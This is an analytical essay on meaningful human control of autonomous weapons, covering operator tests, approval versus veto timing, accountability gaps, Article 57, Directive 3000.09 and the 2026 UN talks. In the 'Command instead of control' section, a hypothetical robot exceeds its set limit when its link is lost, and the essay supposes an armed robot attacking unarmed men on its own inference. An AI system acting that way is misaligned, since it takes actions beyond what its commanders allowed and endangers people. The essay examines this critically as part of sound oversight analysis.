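Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines, so they are hard to apply to one person at a screen. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that are more practical and that earlier reviewers found in most definitions. The operator needs training and clear information, and also needs a means of intervening and enough time to use it. The system has to be predictable and well tested, and somebody has to be accountable for it throughout its life. Together with tracking and tracing, these elements suggest four tests for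 an operator during a mission.

The operator must be able to state who or what the attack would hit and why it would be lawful, based on evidence he could describe to someone else. For example, he could say that a man is aiming a rifle at the patrol, but it would not be enough to say that the software marked the man. He also has to know his equipment's weaknesses, such as a detector's tendency to mistake puddles for vehicles.

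He needs time to notice a new fact, judge it and respond before the shot. Otherwise the fact can't affect what happens.

A remote operator needs to be able to stop the attack. A stop button that depends on the communications link does not ensure this if the machine is set to finish the attack on its own when the link is lost.

Finally, the operator needs the authority to refuse an attack without asking anyone, and whoever has the authority to order the attack needs to know what the operator knows. An operator who could stop an attack but expects to be punished for it does not have that authority.

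Meeting one of these tests well doesn't make up for failing another. In Kabul, eight hours of watching the car did not make up for the hurried check of the courtyard. In Uruzgan, different people met different tests. The analysts in Florida knew about the children but couldn't stop the strike or speak to the captain, who could forbid it but didn't know what they had seen.

### The doorway under each arrangement

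The table applies the tests to the operator in the basement when he directs the two soldiers, when he drives the armed robot, and when he supervises software that aims the robot's gun.

| Test | Directing the soldiers | Driving the robot | Supervising the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees the yard, but relies on the soldiers for the hands | Sees the hands on the zoomed camera, but not the corner of the house | Sees the robot's picture with a label already on it |
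| Time | Half a minute, minus about six seconds for each spoken warning | As long as the robot and the soldiers can wait | As long as the software allows |
| Power to stop | Can say "hold fire", but the soldiers have the triggers | Can decline to fire | Depends on what the software does if he stays silent |
| Authority | Can warn, while the commander gives the orders | Needs the commander's approval or standing rules | Needs the same, plus limits on what the software may attack |

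An operator directing soldiers strictly fails the test of power, because a soldier can fire before the operator finishes a word. This matters little if the soldiers are judging for themselves, since they can see the figure and respond to what it does. But if they shoot because he said "rifle", it matters a great deal, because they are relying on his knowledge, which may come from an image in which the figure is 8 pixels wide. An operator who tells soldiers to shoot should therefore know at least as much as he would need to pull the trigger himself.

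Driving the robot comes closest to passing all four tests, because the person who looks is also the person who fires. The weak point is authority. If the operator asks the commander for permission and the commander says "yes" while watching the other mission, the approval comes from the person who knows less. The commander could look at the picture first, or delegate the decision to the operator in advance, within set limits.

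Much depends on what the software does if the operator does nothing. Suppose the picture and the command take 1 second in total to travel, the operator needs 4 seconds to notice the alert and 10 to examine the figure, and the commander takes 8 to answer, for a total of 23 seconds. If the software waits for approval, the robot doesn't fire in the meantime. If it fires unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, he has 7 seconds to spare. With a 10-second countdown, he has to object before he has finished looking or let the robot shoot. Allowing him to object without asking the commander would cut the total to 15 seconds, which is still too long.

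The choice between approval and veto also matters when an operator has too many alerts to review. A person supervises the software either way, but only a veto system attacks objects he hasn't reviewed. In the invented example of a detector whose alerts are right only 18 percent of the time, suppose he doesn't get to 10 of 100 alerts. An approval system leaves those 10 objects alone, including about two real targets. A veto system attacks all 10, including about eight that are not targets.

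If the robot fires with nobody watching, the operator passes none of the tests when the figure appears. Any human control has to come from decisions somebody made earlier.

### Must somebody understand each attack?

The case against such weapons can be set out in four premises:

1. Nobody should carry out an attack for which no person can answer.
2. A person can answer for an attack only by controlling it.
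3. Controlling an attack requires understanding that particular attack while it is still possible to stop it.
4. When a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human on the loop, nobody has that understanding.

If all four are true, nobody should use such weapons. Human Rights Watch took this position in 2016, calling for control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" (quoted in Wood). Hardly anyone in the debate denies that a person must answer for an attack. The main dispute is whether control requires understanding the particular attack as it happens.

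The best reason to think so is that the decisive fact often appears late. For example, two men might hold up a piece of cardboard, or a child might walk into a courtyard. Someone who approved the attack an hour earlier could not have taken such an event into account, however careful they were.

Wood objects that the requirement would rule out too much. Defences against incoming missiles often have to fire without waiting for a person, and few people want to ban them. Someone who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery can't see who is there at the moment of impact either. The phrase "individual attack" is also unclear, because one weapon can scatter many warheads, and in the law of war an "attack" can be an operation made up of many strikes.

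Supporters of the requirement could reply by limiting it to attacks on people. The Red Cross already wants to prohibit autonomous systems that target people directly and only restrict others. An incoming missile can't surrender, so a defence against it doesn't need an operator to watch for signs of surrender. Supporters would still have to explain why artillery may fire at soldiers whom nobody can see. Part of the answer is that a shell usually lands within a minute or two and does not select which people to hit.

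Wood himself thinks that decisions before launch can provide enough control. He uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. People need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop. His main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors, which can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The person who launches it can keep it away from farms and building sites, use it at night when farmers are at home, set it to switch off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood says that if that person understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do within those limits, it extends that person's will and is under their control, even though they can't call it back.

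Wood's view is less permissive than it may sound, because he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field and assumes that users are trying to obey the law. He also thinks that a human in the loop can have less control than the person who launches an autonomous weapon. Someone planning a launch has to think about the place, the targets and the bystanders, whereas someone who gets a recommendation from a machine may just go along with it, which Wood calls "will-offloading". The officers' account of Lavender, with about 20 seconds for each name, would fit that description.

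But Wood's argument works better for tanks than for people. A tank usually remains a military target whatever its crew is doing, whereas a soldier stops being one the moment he clearly surrenders, and a resident never was one. A robot can't determine from rules set at the base whether the person in the doorway lives there. Wood would advise keeping the weapon out of that village. His conditions might allow it in a trench where only soldiers go, and the men with the cardboard sign would then depend on software to recognise that they were surrendering.

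Time also weakens his comparison with a grenade, which explodes within seconds. Suppose that in each minute there is a 1 percent chance that a civilian enters the area. The chance that at least one has done so after t minutes is

1 − 0.99ᵗ

This rises from 1 percent after one minute to 45 percent after an hour. Wood accepts that a longer gap between release and impact calls for more precautions. On these figures, searching for an hour would require either a way to keep civilians out or a weapon that reliably recognises them.

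Another problem is that his idea of control excludes very little. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. That may be a sensible use of the word, but it means a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be about to kill the wrong people. Protection then has to come from other rules, above all those on precautions.

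### Judgement spread over many people

All four premises refer to "a person", but several people usually shape an attack. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, summarises its author's three-part series in International Law Studies, which divides human control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which kinds of target. Operators guide it, observe it and end attacks that are going wrong. The author thinks operators in some ways have the least control, because they get tired, tend to trust the machine and often can't keep up with it.

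Other people decide much of the result of the four tests before the operator sits down, so the picture of him as the last safeguard is incomplete. In the doorway case, a developer who makes the label read "long object" instead of "rifle" may do more for the operator's judgement than an instruction to be careful. A commander's choice to require approval rather than allow a veto determines whether the operator has enough time.

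The danger is that many people each make a small judgement and nobody understands the attack as a whole. A developer may have tested the software properly without ever imagining this door, while the commander trusts the tests and the operator trusts both of them. The Air Force's inspector general described the Kabul strike as a breakdown of the whole process, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The series partly addresses this by asking states to specify who makes each judgement, when and how. That would help investigators afterwards, but to prevent a bad strike, somebody also has to combine what each person knows before the shot, which nobody did in Uruzgan.

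### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace constant supervision with what they call meaningful human command. They argue that constant supervision of a weapon requires a live link, which the enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person slows the weapon down. Armies that practise mission command already leave the method to subordinates, and Hepworth and colleagues would treat a capable machine in a similar way. In their view, the commander needs only justified confidence in how the machine behaves within set limits. They don't claim that the machine can trust its commander as a soldier would.

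They illustrate this with a hypothetical ground robot that evacuates an unconscious soldier. It offers the commander three routes, and he picks one partly hidden by trees. He tells the robot to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When its wheels raise dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The robot asks for approval, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without it. The commander hears about it later and approves.

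Most people would want an ambulance to do the same. The example is much less reassuring as a model for weapons, because the robot went beyond its limit at the moment it lost contact. An armed robot might have orders to clear a trench and attack only armed people. If it found three unarmed men and couldn't reach its commander, it might attack them because it inferred that clearing the trench was the point of the mission. The commander's reply would come too late to save them. Losing the link should therefore reduce what an armed robot is allowed to do. It should still be able to withdraw or wait, but not to choose new people to attack.

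Delegating limited tasks to a robot can still be reasonable if the limits still hold when the communication link is lost. An operator might let the robot choose its own route to the house but keep every decision to fire for himself. Without having to drive, he could spend more time watching the figure.

Hepworth and colleagues also move accountability from the individual supervisor towards the military unit, with its established rules and chain of command. This reflects how armies work, but a criminal court tries people rather than units. If a robot misinterprets an aim that its commander expressed clearly, the commander may have done nothing wrong, and holding the unit accountable doesn't identify who should have prevented the mistake.

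### When a powerless operator takes the blame

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when there may be nobody to blame. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, it might be unfair to blame its programmers or the commander who sent it, and pointless to blame the machine. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. Somebody does always decide to use it, but that decision doesn't make a person blameworthy for a result that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

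The human closest to an automated system can also unfairly take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

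She was partly to blame, but her job was to watch a machine that almost always worked, which people do badly. A military operator could be in a worse position even if he never looked away. If he had a 10-second countdown for a task that takes 23 seconds, he would run out of time, and the log would record that he "did not object", which an investigator could mistake for consent.

The four tests can help divide the blame more fairly. An operator who had the knowledge, time, power and authority to stop an attack but didn't use them should answer for it. An army that wants a human to answer for each attack has to give its operators all four. If an operator lacked one of them, investigators should ask who set the countdown, chose the fallback or gave him so many feeds. That person is usually easy to identify, since someone has to approve the settings.

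### Precautions and the duty to cancel

The laws of war already contain part of these tests. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacks where that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The protocol doesn't bind the United States, but the US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

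"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so better equipment can raise the standard an operator must meet. If the ground robot can safely zoom in on the figure's hands, an operator who has it fire from the drone's blurred picture alone may not have done everything feasible. But taking ten seconds to look may not be feasible if Russian drones are about to destroy the robot and the soldiers are under fire.

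Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. When Britain joined the protocol, it stated that this duty falls only on people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. These conditions are close to the tests of authority and power. Britain's reading is fair to individuals, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but an army could reduce the number of people with the duty by giving fewer of them a stop button. If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, the duty has almost no effect from then on, so the precautions before launch have to be stricter.

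Commanders have a separate responsibility for their subordinates' crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known that forces under his effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule also covers a person who effectively acts as a commander, so Vito's lack of an officer's rank would not exempt him at the Nemesis post. But the rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, and an operator who honestly and reasonably mistakes a resident for a soldier usually has not committed one.

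### Directive 3000.09 and NATO's study

In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

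Besides "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive requires training and controls that help an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service, operators and commanders must be trained in what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily. Wood adds that the system must show its status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules support the tests of knowledge and power, but the directive sets no minimum time for examining a target and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

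It is also unclear how far an operator's approval extends. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive doesn't settle whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose, or whether the commander who approved the original plan is responsible for what they hit.

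The American standard is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains the American view that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A defence against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than an attack drone over a city. This is partly sensible, since a 20-second review would make many defences useless. But the article warns that when targets arrive in great numbers, a flexible standard can shrink to nominal approval. If the rule sets no numerical limits, an overloaded operator cannot cite it when he asks for more time.

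Other American documents differ on human control. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. That summer, the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill that would write human judgement and ultimate human responsibility into law. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

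NATO has studied the question without setting a rule. In January 2026, its Science and Technology Organization published a report with 17 possible ways to secure meaningful human control, from technical design to situation awareness and training. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* summarises the report as treating control as a property of people, machines and organisations together that needs attention throughout a system's life. This view agrees with the International Law Studies series, and it leaves each army to decide how much control is enough.

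### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that an expert group's draft text used "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that systems that select and attack targets without human intervention comply with the law. A 2025 version that Wood quotes also required a weapon's effects to be predictable and "traceable" for those responsible, which resembles the tracing condition.

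More than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind at the group's session in March. The American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith describes an operator's state of mind, and the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul apparently had it. Control also depends on whether the operator could see enough and could stop the attack. The group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained elements for an instrument but left open whether it should be binding.

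The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with them. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 states favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus among the treaty's 128 parties, so any one party could have blocked the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

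In the early hours of 21 November 2026, states gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the states have agreed for the first time to draw up an instrument, but those that oppose binding rules can block them again in 2028.

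Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees that called for an instrument. States have left the consensus process before, when they agreed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of a new one too.

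### A voice on the radio

All these policies and talks start from the weapon. The UN draft covers systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) distinguishes these from a remotely operated drone, whose operator may make every decision about force. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed remotely operated platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore doesn't cover the drone that watches the house from 500 metres, or, arguably, an explosive drone that a pilot steers by hand into its target.

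An operator who talks to soldiers is further outside the idea of meaningful human control, because he may not be using a weapon at all. If he says "rifle" and they shoot, the general law of war still applies to everyone. The soldiers have to take precautions and refuse a clearly unlawful order. The operator may count as someone who decided upon the attack if they treat his words as orders, but Article 57 has no test for how much influence turns advice into a decision. He can be guilty of a war crime if he deliberately gives a false description to get a civilian killed, but his responsibility is much less certain if he was careless and the soldiers trusted him.

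Neither the directive nor the UN draft limits how many squads such an operator may follow, requires him to say which camera he is using, or determines whether he may tell soldiers to fire without asking the commander. One reason is that armies have long directed soldiers by radio and cover it in their own orders and training, sometimes strictly. The American military requires the controllers who guide aircraft to their targets to qualify and keep requalifying, because a pilot may drop a bomb based on what they say. An operator who guides two soldiers to a doorway has a similar influence over whom they shoot, but no international rule requires him to be trained for it.
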